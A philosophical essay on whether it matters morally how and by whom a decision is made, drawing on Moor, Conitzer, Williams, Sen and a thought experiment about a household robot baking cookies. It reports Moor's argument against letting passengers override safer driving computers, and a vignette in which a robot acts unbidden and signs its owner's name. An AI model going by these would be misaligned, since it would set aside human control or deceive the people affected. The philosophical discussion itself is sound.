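# Whether it matters morally how a decision is made, and by whom, apart from its outcome

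## The question, and how to separate a process from its outcome

Two decisions can have the same outcome but differ in who made them or how. Moral philosophers disagree about whether such differences ever matter in themselves. Some hold that a way of deciding is good only because it tends to produce good results. Others hold that a person can have a justified complaint about how a decision was made even when the decision was right. In economics, Sen (1997) noted in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. This leaves open whether morality should give those preferences any weight of their own.

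Suppose a woman claims a disability benefit reserved for people who cannot walk fifty metres without help. According to her medical report, she can walk two hundred. In one case, an official invites her in, listens for half an hour while she describes her condition, checks the report and refuses the claim. Nothing she says changes the facts. In the other case, a machine processes the same form and report and refuses the claim. Both refusals are correct, and the same letter reaches her on the same day. What, if anything, is morally different?

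In *What does it mean to have a value?*, Moore and Gottlieb ask Stanford students a general form of this question: if a system reaches the same moral decisions as people do, is it important that it also reasons the way they do? They also raise an objection. Someone whom a robot is cutting into little pieces may not care whether the robot's action counts as morally wrong, so why care about anything beyond what the system can do? They suggest one possible answer, that people care how other people reason as well as how they behave. A doubter can reply that this concern makes sense only because how a person reasons today is good evidence of how they will behave tomorrow.

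### Outcome, process and value

The outcome of a decision is what results from it, described without mentioning how anyone reached the decision or who made it. The process is the steps that lead to the decision, including the reasons considered and the people who get a hearing. The decision-maker is the person, group or machine that settles what to do. In the benefit case, the outcome is a correct refusal and a letter, and everything that happened in the office beforehand is part of the process.

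Philosophers often define consequences more broadly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* counts the action itself, along with everything it brings about, among the action's overall consequences. Under that definition the puzzle disappears, because refusing a claim after a hearing and refusing it without one are different actions and so could never have quite the same consequences. The narrower sense keeps the puzzle open, but the two refusals must then have the same effects. If the woman goes home comforted because an official listened to her, her comfort is part of the outcome, and the outcomes differ. We have to suppose that she feels the same in both cases, and that the office's reputation and the next applicant's chances are the same too.

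Something has instrumental value when it is good because of what it brings about, and final value when it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a series of questions about why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that they have what they need, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. The explanations eventually end with something that is good for its own sake. A hearing could have either kind of value, or both. It might help officials avoid mistakes and also be worth having when it prevents none.

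*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes a view on which a thing's final value, its value for its own sake, can depend on more than its internal properties. On this view, two identical letters of refusal need not be equally good. The standard example of such value, from Shelly Kagan, is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. An exact copy would write just as well, but the original may be worth keeping for its own sake because of its history. Some philosophers instead place the value in a fact, such as the fact that Lincoln signed with that pen, so that the history becomes internal to the thing valued. Both accounts allow that a refusal by someone who listened could differ in value from the same refusal by a machine, but neither gives any reason to believe that it does.

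Three families of moral theory approach the benefit case differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Deontologists reject that view and hold that a duty or a right can require or forbid a choice whether or not its results are better on balance. The encyclopedia's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts these two kinds of theory, which assess choices, with virtue ethics, which assesses what kind of person someone is and should be.

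### What "process matters" can mean

Someone who thinks the machine's refusal is morally worse could have any of several complaints in mind, and these are easier to separate than one might expect.

The complaint might be about credit. An official who weighs the evidence carefully and gets the answer right deserves some praise, and perhaps nobody does when a machine gets it right. Or the complaint might be about reasons. An official could refuse the claim because an honest reading of the rules required it, or out of dislike for the woman and happen to be correct. Most people would think better of the honest official, though the woman would receive the same letter. Both versions concern the merit of whoever decided, and it is not obvious that the woman herself has lost anything.

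Another idea is that people should make their own choices. This has little bearing on the refusal, since the woman was never going to rule on her own claim. It would matter more if the machine had also decided for her whether to apply. A further idea is that those who decide owe the people affected certain treatment, such as a chance to speak or an explanation. In this case the complaint is clearly hers, and she could make it while admitting that she had no right to the money.

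Two further complaints concern who makes the decision. Perhaps only some people or bodies have the right to decide who receives public money, however well others would do it. And perhaps someone must answer for each refusal, by defending it when challenged and taking the blame if it was wrong, which a machine may be unable to do. In their account of moral agency, Moore and Gottlieb distinguish the right to make moral decisions from being open to blame, and both from the practical ability to choose among actions.

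A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. If a named civil servant answers for every refusal the machine issues, that satisfies someone who cares only about answerability, but the woman still has had no hearing. If an official with no authority over benefits hears her out and then sends the refusal anyway, she has had a hearing, but from someone with no right to decide. The claims also involve different kinds of value. A hearing may have procedural value, meaning final value that belongs to the way a decision is made. Credit may have agency-based value, which depends on a particular agent having done or decided the thing. A deontologist may use neither label and hold simply that the woman has a right to a hearing, whether or not giving her one makes the world better.

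### Matched pairs

The two refusals form a matched pair, meaning two cases with the same outcome that differ only in process or decision-maker. Philosophers have long used such pairs on other questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* takes its classic example from James Rachels, who in 1975 compared two men, Smith and Jones. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expected readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. As in a controlled experiment, the method changes one factor, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the moral verdict changes.

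By that standard the benefit pair has a fault, because it changes two factors together: the official is a human being and also listens. Two more cases pull these apart. In one, an official refuses the claim on the papers without ever meeting the woman. In the other, a machine interviews her and processes her answers along with the report. If the hearing is what counts, the official who never meets her does no better than the machine that never asks. If a human decision-maker is what counts, the interview with the machine is no improvement. (Whether a machine can give anyone a hearing in the sense that matters is itself open to dispute.)

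Cases can also differ in a way that their author overlooked. Scott Hill objected that Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, while Smith had no chance to just let him die. Hill's *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* offers a pair in which the options are the same. Jones is about to release a gentle but deadly gas when he notices that an unrelated leak will kill the child anyway. In one version he stands by, and in the other he insists on patching the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill judges the second at least a bit worse. The benefit pair has a flaw similar to the one Hill found, since the official could have skipped the hearing but the machine could not have done anything else. People may therefore admire the official partly for choosing to listen, which affects how much credit the official deserves, not what the office owed the woman.

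### Outcomes that will not stay equal

An author can stipulate that two outcomes are the same, but readers bring their own expectations, including doubts about how accurately machines judge. Suppose a reader expects an official to get one refusal in twenty wrong and a machine one in ten. Told that both refusals in the pair were correct, the reader concludes that the machine was lucky, still objects to its use, and reports that the way of deciding matters in itself. But this objection is about outcomes, because it rests on the risk that the machine will wrongly refuse other claimants, or the same woman on another day.

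One check is to reverse the reader's expectation by saying that the machine gets only one refusal in forty wrong, and see whether the objection remains. If it disappears, it was about accuracy, but if it remains, accuracy may not be the only concern, though the reader may also simply disbelieve the new figure. The check also shows that a pair of cases has to match in the chances of error as well as in the actual results. Consequentialists disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on its actual or its foreseeable consequences, and those who look to the foreseeable ones would condemn a reckless procedure that happened to reach the right answer.

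The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that is there. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, borrows Richard Trammell's example of two different wines that may taste alike once both are mixed with green persimmon juice. Smith and Jones are both willing to see a child dead for an inheritance, which is so appalling that we could easily miss a smaller difference between them. In the benefit pair, the refusal may hide a difference in the same way, because how the office decided can look trivial next to the loss of an income.

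### Kagan's additive fallacy

If someone builds a perfect pair and readers see no moral difference in it, much less follows about other cases than Rachels thought, Kagan argued in *The additive fallacy* (1988). Rachels assumed that if a factor matters at all, it will make a difference in every pair where it alone varies. Kagan traced this assumption to the view that each factor contributes its own positive or negative amount and that the moral status of the act is the total. Kagan asked why the amounts should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way.

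A case in which a hearing makes no moral difference cannot show that hearings have no moral importance of their own. In one such case, a housing office has one flat and many applicants in equal need, so it holds a lottery. On one occasion the official lets every applicant speak before drawing the ticket, and on another the official simply draws it. The losers on the second occasion have little to complain of, since nothing they could have said would have affected the draw. But a hearing might matter in proportion to how far the decision rests on a judgment about the person. If we score this reliance on judgment at 0 for the lottery and 5 for a benefit claim that depends on such a judgment, and multiply by 1 if there is a hearing and by 0 if there is none, the hearing adds nothing in the lottery and 5 in the benefit case. The scores illustrate this possibility but do not prove that hearings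 matter.

Actual pairs of cases do give conflicting results. Woollard describes a mountain rescuer who is driving two injured people to hospital and passes Charlie, who is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. The two passengers would die if the rescuer stopped to free Charlie, so driving on is permissible. If the boulder instead blocks the road, and the rescuer can get through only by pushing it onto Charlie, pushing it is wrong. One person dies and two live in both cases, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it seems to matter a great deal here, though it seems not to matter at all in the case of the two cousins. Kagan attributes such conflicts to other features of a situation, which can undermine or override a factor that normally counts.

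Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks the trouble lies in a careless way of adding. Brown considers a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. If the value of "she is virtuous and happy" were the value of "she is virtuous" plus the value of "she is happy", happiness would have to contribute the same amount in both people, and the Kantian view would be impossible. But this rule counts overlapping parts twice. "X and X" means no more than X, so the value of X would have to equal twice itself, which is true only if everything has a value of zero. A sounder rule adds to the value of X only what Y contributes beyond it. For the virtuous person, the extra part is "if she is virtuous, she is happy", and for the vicious person it is "if she is not virtuous, she is happy". Those two statements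 can differ in value, so one can keep addition and still reject the inference that Rachels drew.

A sound pair of cases in which the process makes a difference supports the claim that process matters at least sometimes. Someone who thinks that only outcomes count can't establish that view with a pair in which the process makes no difference, because it might still matter in other situations. They also have to explain each apparent difference as a difference in results.

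Defenders of process must also be clear about what they are claiming. Warren Quinn points out that a factor can make an act harder to justify without making an unjustified act worse. Police officers may enter a home without permission on grounds that would not excuse an ordinary citizen, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. An office might likewise need a strong reason to skip a hearing, and a reader who asks only which refusal is worse could miss that. Woollard notes that a contrast can show at most that many people treat a distinction as morally significant, which leaves open whether it is. Anyone who sides with the official must still explain what a hearing gives to a woman who would have lost anyway.

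## The view that only outcomes matter

The instrumental view judges a way of deciding only by its results. On this view, if the result is the same with or without the hearing, the hearing gives her nothing and she has no complaint about going without it. Its supporters can still favour hearings where these prevent mistakes or make a refusal easier to accept, but they would drop hearings where something else helps more. Some philosophers defend democracy in the same way, as the procedure most likely to produce good laws.

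The best argument for the view is that people can be harmed when an office values how a decision is made over its outcome. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 valid claims and a machine wrongly refuses 25. If the office keeps its officials because it values human decisions for their own sake, 25 more people in every 1,000 go without money that they need and have a right to. They could fairly ask why they should lose that money so that a human can make the decision.

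### Moor on decisions by computers

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) applied the instrumental view to machines. Moor first addressed the objection that computers do not make decisions. Deciding can mean just settling on an option, as when someone picks a card for a magician, or it can also include looking for options and weighing them. Moor thought computers could decide in this broader sense too, and gave the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it might reach, and adjusted its scoring as it played more games. Moor also did not think a decision-maker has to be conscious of deciding, since drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

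Another objection was that the people who use computers are the ones who decide. Moor replied that this confuses the ability to make a decision with the power to make it. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but an election gives only one person at a time the power to make them. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can hand power to a computer in the same way, so whether a computer can decide something well and whether we should let it are separate questions.

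Moor thought that only evidence could show how well a computer decides, and that the right kind of evidence depends on the decision. When the standards are clear, each decision turns out right or wrong, so if someone regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. When the standards are fuzzy, as in choosing a career or grading students, people may not agree on which decisions were correct, so the justifications matter more. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, used more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

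On this view, an explanation is useful as evidence of competence. The rule about walking fifty metres is fairly clear, so an office with a good record of applying it would have little need to explain its decisions. If the benefit were instead for people who cannot reasonably manage alone, the office would have to give reasons, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it was deciding well. But those reasons would be for whoever was checking its work, and the woman would have no special claim to them. Someone who thinks the office owes her an explanation would want her to have one even if its record were perfect.

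The same disagreement arises in Moor's reply to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum had argued that computers should not do the work of judges or psychiatrists, because even their correct decisions would rest on bases that no human being should accept. Moor answered that an outsider with enough information can be competent, as a visiting physician may be in an unfamiliar culture, and that a computer might even justify its rulings with a superb theory of justice. This is a good answer to the claim that computers must decide badly, but Weizenbaum objected to how a computer would reach its decisions, including those he allowed might be correct.

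### Three maxims and one exception

Moor then considered three general limits on what computers may decide, and called them dubious maxims. The first would bar computers from any decision that people want to make. This makes some sense, since a computer that told people which shoe to put on first would make their lives worse however well it chose. But Moor thought that if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than people, the lives saved would outweigh the pleasure and freedom of deciding.

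Under the second maxim, computers should not make decisions that people make more competently. Moor replied that some work, such as long space flights, is so dull or dangerous that it may be better to accept somewhat worse decisions and spare people from doing it. Under the third maxim, people should be able to override every decision a computer makes. Moor imagined computers that drive cars much more safely than people do, with accidents increasing sharply whenever passengers take over. There would then be a strong argument for not letting passengers override the computer.

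Each time, Moor describes a situation in which breaking the rule has much better consequences. These cases count against a rule with no exceptions, but they don't show that only consequences matter. A person could believe that patients have a claim to make their own medical decisions, whatever the results, and still agree that saving enough lives would override it. Moor goes further and recommends judging computers' decisions by how well they promote our values and goals. Even a right to have a human decide one's case would have to promote those values and goals to be justified.

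Moor's one exception is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them should come first. We judge everything else by these values, and by definition there is nothing further to judge them by. Since we want computers to work for our ends, we should not let them change those ends, for example by promoting their own welfare at the expense of ours.

Part of this follows from the instrumental view. If people want human happiness, by their present standard it would be bad to let a computer turn them into servants of its own welfare, but it would be just as bad to let a parliament or a prophet do the same. The argument gives people a reason to protect their values from everyone, including themselves. But Moor does not forbid people from changing their basic values, and observes only that they rarely decide to.

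The argument also does not justify the word "never", because Moor's method of attacking the maxims works here too. Suppose a society's only basic goal is happiness, and its members would be happier if they also came to value knowledge for its own sake. If only a computer could bring about that change, their present goal would be a reason to let it. Priorities raise a different problem. If people have never decided how much truth matters when it conflicts with happiness, they have no existing ranking that a computer could get wrong, so the instrumental test gives no result.

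Two imagined cases suggest what Moor may have been relying on. In one country, people argue for thirty years and come to care less about wealth and more about truth. In another, a computer works out the same priorities and quietly steers everyone towards them over the same period. Life afterwards is equally good in both countries. Someone who objects only to what happened in the second seems to think that people should choose their own values, which is a claim about who decides. Moor could reply that governing ourselves is one of our basic values, since the article's list of examples (human life and happiness, less suffering, truth and understanding) ends with "etc." The exception would then be much easier to defend, but only because governing ourselves would be one of the things we want to promote.

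### What the view can say for human decision-makers

The usual reasons for automating moral decisions would appeal to an instrumentalist. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, gives seven, without claiming that they outweigh the drawbacks. Machines can be faster, handle more cases, search through more combinations of options, predict some consequences better and cost less. They can also make decisions when people are tired, drunk or biased. Conitzer's case for the remaining reason, transparency, is also practical, though transparency may sound like a concern with process for its own sake. A program that matches kidney donors with patients cannot take a bribe, and auditors can test it on as many made-up patients as they like.

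An instrumentalist can also have good reasons to keep people involved, such as their ability to catch mistakes. Conitzer holds that the risk in automating a decision depends largely on whether anyone can review it. When a self-driving car must brake or swerve, there is no time for review, so there is no obvious limit to how badly things could go. If a program makes millions of small decisions about which advertisements to show, people can check a sample. With a new drug, people may have time to check but be unable to understand how the program reached its answer.

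A human reviewer improves outcomes only by correcting more mistakes than they add. Suppose a machine gets 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. If a reviewer corrects half of them, 10 remain. But if the reviewer also wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 correct decisions, that adds about 10 new mistakes, bringing the total back to about 20. A careless reviewer would make things worse, as the passengers did in Moor's example of the cars. Review can also bring back the bias or corruption that the machine was meant to prevent. Conitzer suggests that overruling the machine might require a large majority of human judges.

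Another reason to keep people making decisions is that they may forget how without practice. A reviewer who hasn't judged a case in ten years will probably be worse at spotting a bad one, so handing over decisions now could make mistakes harder to catch later. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines AI that carries out every task perfectly once people have set its goals. Yao argues that people would still need to be able to question the goals, ask for reasons and challenge the results, and that they may lose these abilities while the work looks better than ever. The argument is conceptual, and Yao does not measure how much skill anyone has lost.

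Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman have a similar worry. They fear that AI will erode practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) thinks this is less likely than it sounds. Machines cannot bear responsibility for moral decisions, so people have an incentive to keep thinking about them, and discussing them with a machine might even make people wiser. Whether the incentive is strong enough depends on the workplace. A caseworker who must answer for 200 machine-written refusals a day has a reason to read them carefully but no time to. Yao's point about missed practice would then apply even though a person formally remained in charge.

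Both points are about long-run results, and neither gives the woman whose claim was refused a complaint of her own. An office could let a machine decide her case and have its staff practise on old files. If that kept their judgment as sharp as real cases would, this argument for human decisions would no longer apply. Eisikovits and Feldman have a further argument that might hold even if staff practised on old files. They follow Aristotle in treating the exercise of practical wisdom as part of living well, as well as a means to good decisions. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter can count a wiser life as an outcome, but that benefit goes to the official rather than the woman.

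### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which a person seems to have a reason to refuse a job even though refusing makes the results worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

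A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, would apparently tell George to take the job and regard the answer as obvious, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and that utilitarians reach it without considering the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

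Williams's case is a harder test than a matched pair, because George's refusal would hurt his children and perhaps the victims of future weapons. If the other chemist were no more zealous than George, and George could find a different job at the same pay, the results would be about equal whether or not he refused. A utilitarian would then have no preference, but many people would think that George had a good reason to stay out of the laboratory.

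A utilitarian might try to reach the same conclusion by counting more effects. Perhaps George would feel so guilty that taking the job would do more harm than good. Williams points out that George would feel guilty because he thought he had done wrong, and by utilitarian standards he would be mistaken. A utilitarian should be wary of giving weight to such feelings. Suppose most people in a society are so prejudiced that seeing members of a small minority makes them miserable. If their misery counts in full, driving the minority out could produce the better outcome. A utilitarian who avoids this conclusion by ignoring feelings that rest on mistaken moral views must also ignore George's guilt. Taking the job is also unlikely to set a bad example, since George's choice is not very public.

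Williams's own explanation is that George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments he has built his life around. A utilitarian counts it as one source of satisfaction among many and expects him to give it up when other people's plans make that the best option. George would then simply do whatever best satisfied everyone's wishes, including his own. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and his convictions.

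Williams does not think that integrity always takes priority. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. If Jim shoots one himself, the captain will release the other nineteen. Williams suspects that the utilitarian is right about Jim, though not for purely utilitarian reasons. But he gives no formula for deciding when outcomes override a person's convictions, so a critic can ask why saving nineteen lives is enough and preventing the harm done by a more zealous weapons researcher is not.

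Even if Williams is right about George, the case gives limited support for preferring human decision-makers in general. George has a reason not to do the research himself, and he would have the same reason even if an automated chemist were going to replace him. Williams also notes that the prisoners have no interest in Jim's integrity, although George's wife has some interest in George's. The woman whose claim the office refuses is in much the same position as the prisoners. An official might have a deeply personal reason to decide her case conscientiously, but she could still wonder why that reason should matter to her.

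### Counting the deed as part of the outcome

Consequentialists can also respond to George by changing what counts as an outcome. Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is how things end up, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes how they came about and who made the choice. In the benefit case, the machine's refusal and the official's refusal have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. If comprehensive outcomes are what matter, a person can consistently want the best one and still care who decides.

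Scanlon (2001), in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's Philosophy*, explains that Sen defends this approach with an episode from the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*. On the eve of a just war, the warrior Arjuna hesitates because he will have to kill many people, including some he loves. Krishna tells him to do his duty whatever the consequences. Sen sympathises with Arjuna, who is right to care that he himself will do some of the killing. A neutral observer would also regret the deaths, but would not have that further reason.

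A simple formula expresses the idea:

V = v(result) + w if I did it

Here v(result) is the value of the outcome, and w is the value, positive or negative, of the agent's own part in it. Suppose the research does 6 units of harm if George takes the job and 10 if the other chemist does, including the effects on George's family. If w is zero, accepting scores −6 and refusing scores −10, so George should accept. If doing weapons research himself makes w −5, accepting scores −11 and he should refuse. If it makes w −3, accepting scores −9 and he should still accept. These numbers are invented, and the formula does not determine w.

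This method of turning a rival theory into a form of consequentialism is called consequentializing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it uses "outcome" in the broad sense, which includes the act itself. Whatever makes an act wrong in the rival theory now makes its outcome rank lower. If breaking a promise is wrong, for instance, an outcome that contains a broken promise is to that extent worse.

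This isn't enough to capture what most people think about promises. The encyclopedia describes Abe, who can prevent other people from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Suppose there are five of these people, all the promises are equally serious, and each broken promise scores −1 no matter who breaks it. If Abe breaks his promise, the total is −1, and if he keeps it, the total is −5. By this scoring he should break it, although most people think he should keep it. Making each broken promise count for more doesn't help, because five will always be worse than one.

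The ranking therefore has to differ from person to person. If Abe's own broken promise counts as −10 for him and everyone else's still counts as −1, breaking his promise scores −10 and keeping it scores −5, so he should keep it. For a bystander, all six promises belong to other people, so the score is −1 if Abe breaks his promise and −5 if he keeps it. Abe and the bystander then rank the two outcomes in opposite orders, and neither is mistaken.

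The ranking may also have to depend on time. Suppose that by breaking one promise today Abe can avoid breaking five of his own next week. If each broken promise counts as −10, breaking today's promise scores −10 and keeping it scores −50, so breaking it comes out better even on the ranking made for Abe. If we think he should keep it, a promise he breaks now must count for more than one he breaks later, say −100 against −10. Keeping today's promise then scores −50 and breaking it scores −100. Next week the extra weight will apply to whatever promise he faces then. This is why *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the method as letting value depend on both the agent and the time.

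Scanlon uses a more serious example to argue that a ranking relative to the agent is not enough. You have planted a bomb that will kill five people. You now regret it, but you can defuse the bomb only by killing a sixth person who is in the way. You will have killed five people if you do nothing, but only one if you defuse it. Because the ranking gives heavy weight to your own killings, it favours killing the sixth person. Yet if someone else had planted the bomb, killing to stop it might be wrong under the same ranking. Scanlon finds it implausible that planting the bomb yourself could make it permissible to kill an innocent person. Giving extra weight to what you do now would block this result, but we would still need to know why a killing should matter more to you because you are about to commit it.

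It also seems odd that w represents the agent's own concern. If Jim refuses to shoot because killing someone himself has a special negative value for him, he can seem to be keeping his hands clean at the prisoners' expense. Many people would say that the reason not to kill someone lies in the person who would die. Defenders of consequentializing can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that we owe people respect, that this gives us reason to prefer outcomes in which we do not use them merely as a means, and that the ranking follows from those preferences. On that account, the explanation starts with the respect owed to the victim, even though the ranking is the agent's.

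### Whether the view becomes empty

If w can take any value, consequentialism seems compatible with any moral claim. One can start with any moral theory, rank the outcomes of the acts it permits above the outcomes of the acts it forbids, and then say that people should always bring about the highest-ranked outcome. The new theory permits and forbids the same acts as the old one. If this works for every theory, then we learn nothing about what a theory requires by calling it consequentialist. James Dreier accepts much of this and compares the original theory and its consequentialist version to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

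Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, agrees that consequentialism would be empty if every theory fitted it, but argues that some do not. One example is a theory on which a person can face a choice where every option is wrong. An ordinary ranking of a few options has at least one at the top, possibly tied, and a consequentialist has to permit it. A circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, would have no top option, but Brown disputes that a consequentialist may use one. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing? (2022)* argues that recasting a theory as consequentialist fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. The recast version either leaves out something that those theories count as relevant to what we should do, or includes everything and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

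Some philosophers who use the method have a more modest aim than fitting every theory. They find something compelling in the idea that what we should do depends on which outcomes we have reason to prefer, and they are willing to revise their judgments about both until the two agree. They justify Abe's special ranking by saying that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, which is close to what Williams said about George. This makes the ranking less arbitrary, but critics going back to E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross have suspected that broken promises are bad, if they are bad, because it is wrong to break them, rather than the other way round.

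Scanlon distinguishes two projects. Foundational consequentialism starts with an idea of what is good and uses it to explain right and wrong, so it cannot assume rights and duties when it assigns value to outcomes. Representational consequentialism starts with what people already believe about right and wrong and ranks outcomes to match. Scanlon places Sen in the second group. Only the first project really conflicts with the view that process matters in itself. If the good is simply happiness, for example, a foundational consequentialist must say that the hearing did the woman no good, that Abe should break his promise and that George should probably take the job. A representational consequentialist can add 3 points to every outcome in which the office hears the woman before refusing her claim, but the points only record a belief that she should have a hearing, and someone who doubts that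 belief will want a reason for adding them.

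## Credit for an act, and the example of making cookies

One possible reason it matters who makes a decision is credit, the praise or standing that someone earns because an act or its result is properly theirs. If people have reason to want to do some good themselves, they may lose something when a machine does it for them, even if it does it equally well. Public decisions also involve rights and authority, so the role of credit is easier to isolate in a small act of kindness.

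### Four plates of cookies

Rosa's neighbour, who has just lost his wife, finds a plate of ginger cookies on his doorstep with a card signed "Rosa". In one version, Rosa baked the cookies herself. In another, she bought them from a bakery. In a third, she told her household robot to bake them and take them next door. In the last, the robot noticed that the neighbour was grieving, baked the cookies and signed Rosa's name without telling her. The cookies are identical each time, they comfort him equally, and he never learns how they came to be there.

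Someone who counts only the neighbour's comfort will rank the four plates equally. Most people would still give Rosa the most credit for baking, none for what the robot did on its own, and an intermediate amount for the other two versions. At least five factors could explain these differences in credit.

| Version | Effort | Skill | Control | Idea | Attention to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
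| Rosa bakes | An afternoon | A baker's | Over every step | Hers | Yes |
| Rosa buys | A short trip | Little | Over what she buys and gives | Hers | Yes |
| Rosa instructs the robot | One sentence | Little | Over whether it happens | Hers | Yes |
| The robot acts alone | None | None | None | The robot's | None |

Rosa gives up nearly all the effort and skill when she uses the robot instead of baking, yet she keeps much of the credit. She loses the rest when the robot acts alone. But her control, the idea and her attention all disappear then, so we can't tell from the four versions which of the three matters.

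If Rosa has been worrying about her neighbour all week, her sister suggests cookies, and Rosa has the robot bake them, she deserves almost as much credit as if the idea had been hers. If instead the robot asks whether it should bake something for the man next door, and Rosa says yes without looking up from her phone, she deserves very little credit, even though she had control and could have stopped it with one word. Attention to the neighbour seems to matter more than having the idea or having control, though it isn't enough by itself. If Rosa spends an hour listening to him and the robot then bakes without asking her, she deserves credit for listening but not for the cookies, because the gift isn't hers unless she has some control over it.

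The role of effort is less clear. If the bakery is an hour away through the snow, buying the cookies seems about as kind as baking them. But if the trip takes an hour because Rosa took a wrong turn, the extra time doesn't make the act kinder. Effort seems to count here mainly as a sign of how much she was willing to give up for him.

Credit for skill is different from credit for kindness. The neighbour could be right that Rosa is a wonderful baker only in the first version, but he is right in the first three that it was kind of her to think of him. Rosa can therefore lose all her credit for the cookies and keep her credit for the kindness. (The kindness also depends on her motives, and so on moral worth, the merit of a right act done for the right reasons.) Neither compliment is true of the fourth plate, so if she just smiles when he thanks her for it, she takes credit that isn't hers.

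Some uses of machines fall between the last two versions. Rosa might have told the robot years ago to bake for any neighbour in mourning, and then forgotten about it. She would deserve some credit for caring about her neighbours in general, although she hasn't thought about this one.

Most of these differences concern Rosa, not the man she is comforting. The exception is the fourth plate, which comforts him partly because he wrongly believes that somebody thought of him. Anyone who thinks it bad to take comfort in an illusion can say he has lost something too, even though he will never find out.

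### Achievement and the experience machine

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford gives an account that fits the credit for the cookies themselves. She defines an achievement as a difficult process through which a person competently causes a product. A task is difficult for someone if it takes enough intense effort from them, so it can be difficult for one person and easy for another. A person causes something competently if they understand well enough how their activity brings it about. Someone who throws ingredients into a bowl at random and gets perfect cookies has therefore not achieved anything, however long it took.

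By this standard even the first plate may not be an achievement. Ginger cookies take Rosa little effort if she has baked them a hundred times, but they could be a considerable achievement if her hands shake so badly that measuring the flour takes half an hour. Telling a robot to bake is easy for almost anyone, so Bradford's account explains why Rosa earns no credit as a baker in the third version. But it doesn't explain why she still earns credit as a neighbour, because noticing that someone is sad can also be easy.

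Bradford also thinks that an achievement can have value even if its product has none, since difficult activities exercise a person's will and reason. That would be agency-based value, since it depends on who did the thing. A critic can object that if difficulty adds value, Rosa should bake with one hand tied behind her back. A defender might answer that the handicap would add a little value, but rarely enough to be worth the trouble. People do sometimes think extra difficulty is worth the trouble, as when they climb a mountain instead of taking the cable car.

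Robert Nozick made a more general argument that people want to do things as well as have them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experience they liked. A person floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to the brain, would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have good reasons not to plug in for life, including that we want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.

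The experience machine is a poor test of this claim because it changes two things at once. Inside it, Rosa bakes nothing and no neighbour gets any cookies, so someone who refuses to plug in may care only about the neighbour. Nozick briefly mentioned another device that separates the act from its result. This "result machine" would produce in the real world any result that a person would have produced. Rosa's robot is a result machine for cookies. Nozick found such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

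A machine that produced every result might leave Rosa no life of her own to live, but one that only bakes leaves her plenty. Most people who own a washing machine don't feel that it has taken anything from them. The argument gives people a reason to keep doing some things themselves, but it doesn't settle which things.

Part of people's reluctance to plug in may simply be a preference for the life they already have. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. Close to half of those who learned nothing about their real life outside chose to stay. The same preference could explain some of the resistance to robots that take over familiar work.

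### Achievement gaps, and why blame is easier to earn

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm applied these ideas to employment in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021). Philosophers had already worried about responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Danaher and Nyholm described the reverse, in which things go well but no person has done enough for the success to be their achievement. For example, a doctor who used to recognise rare diseases from faint signs might now confirm what a program has found. The patients do at least as well as before, but the doctor has less to be proud of. Danaher and Nyholm think this matters because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful.

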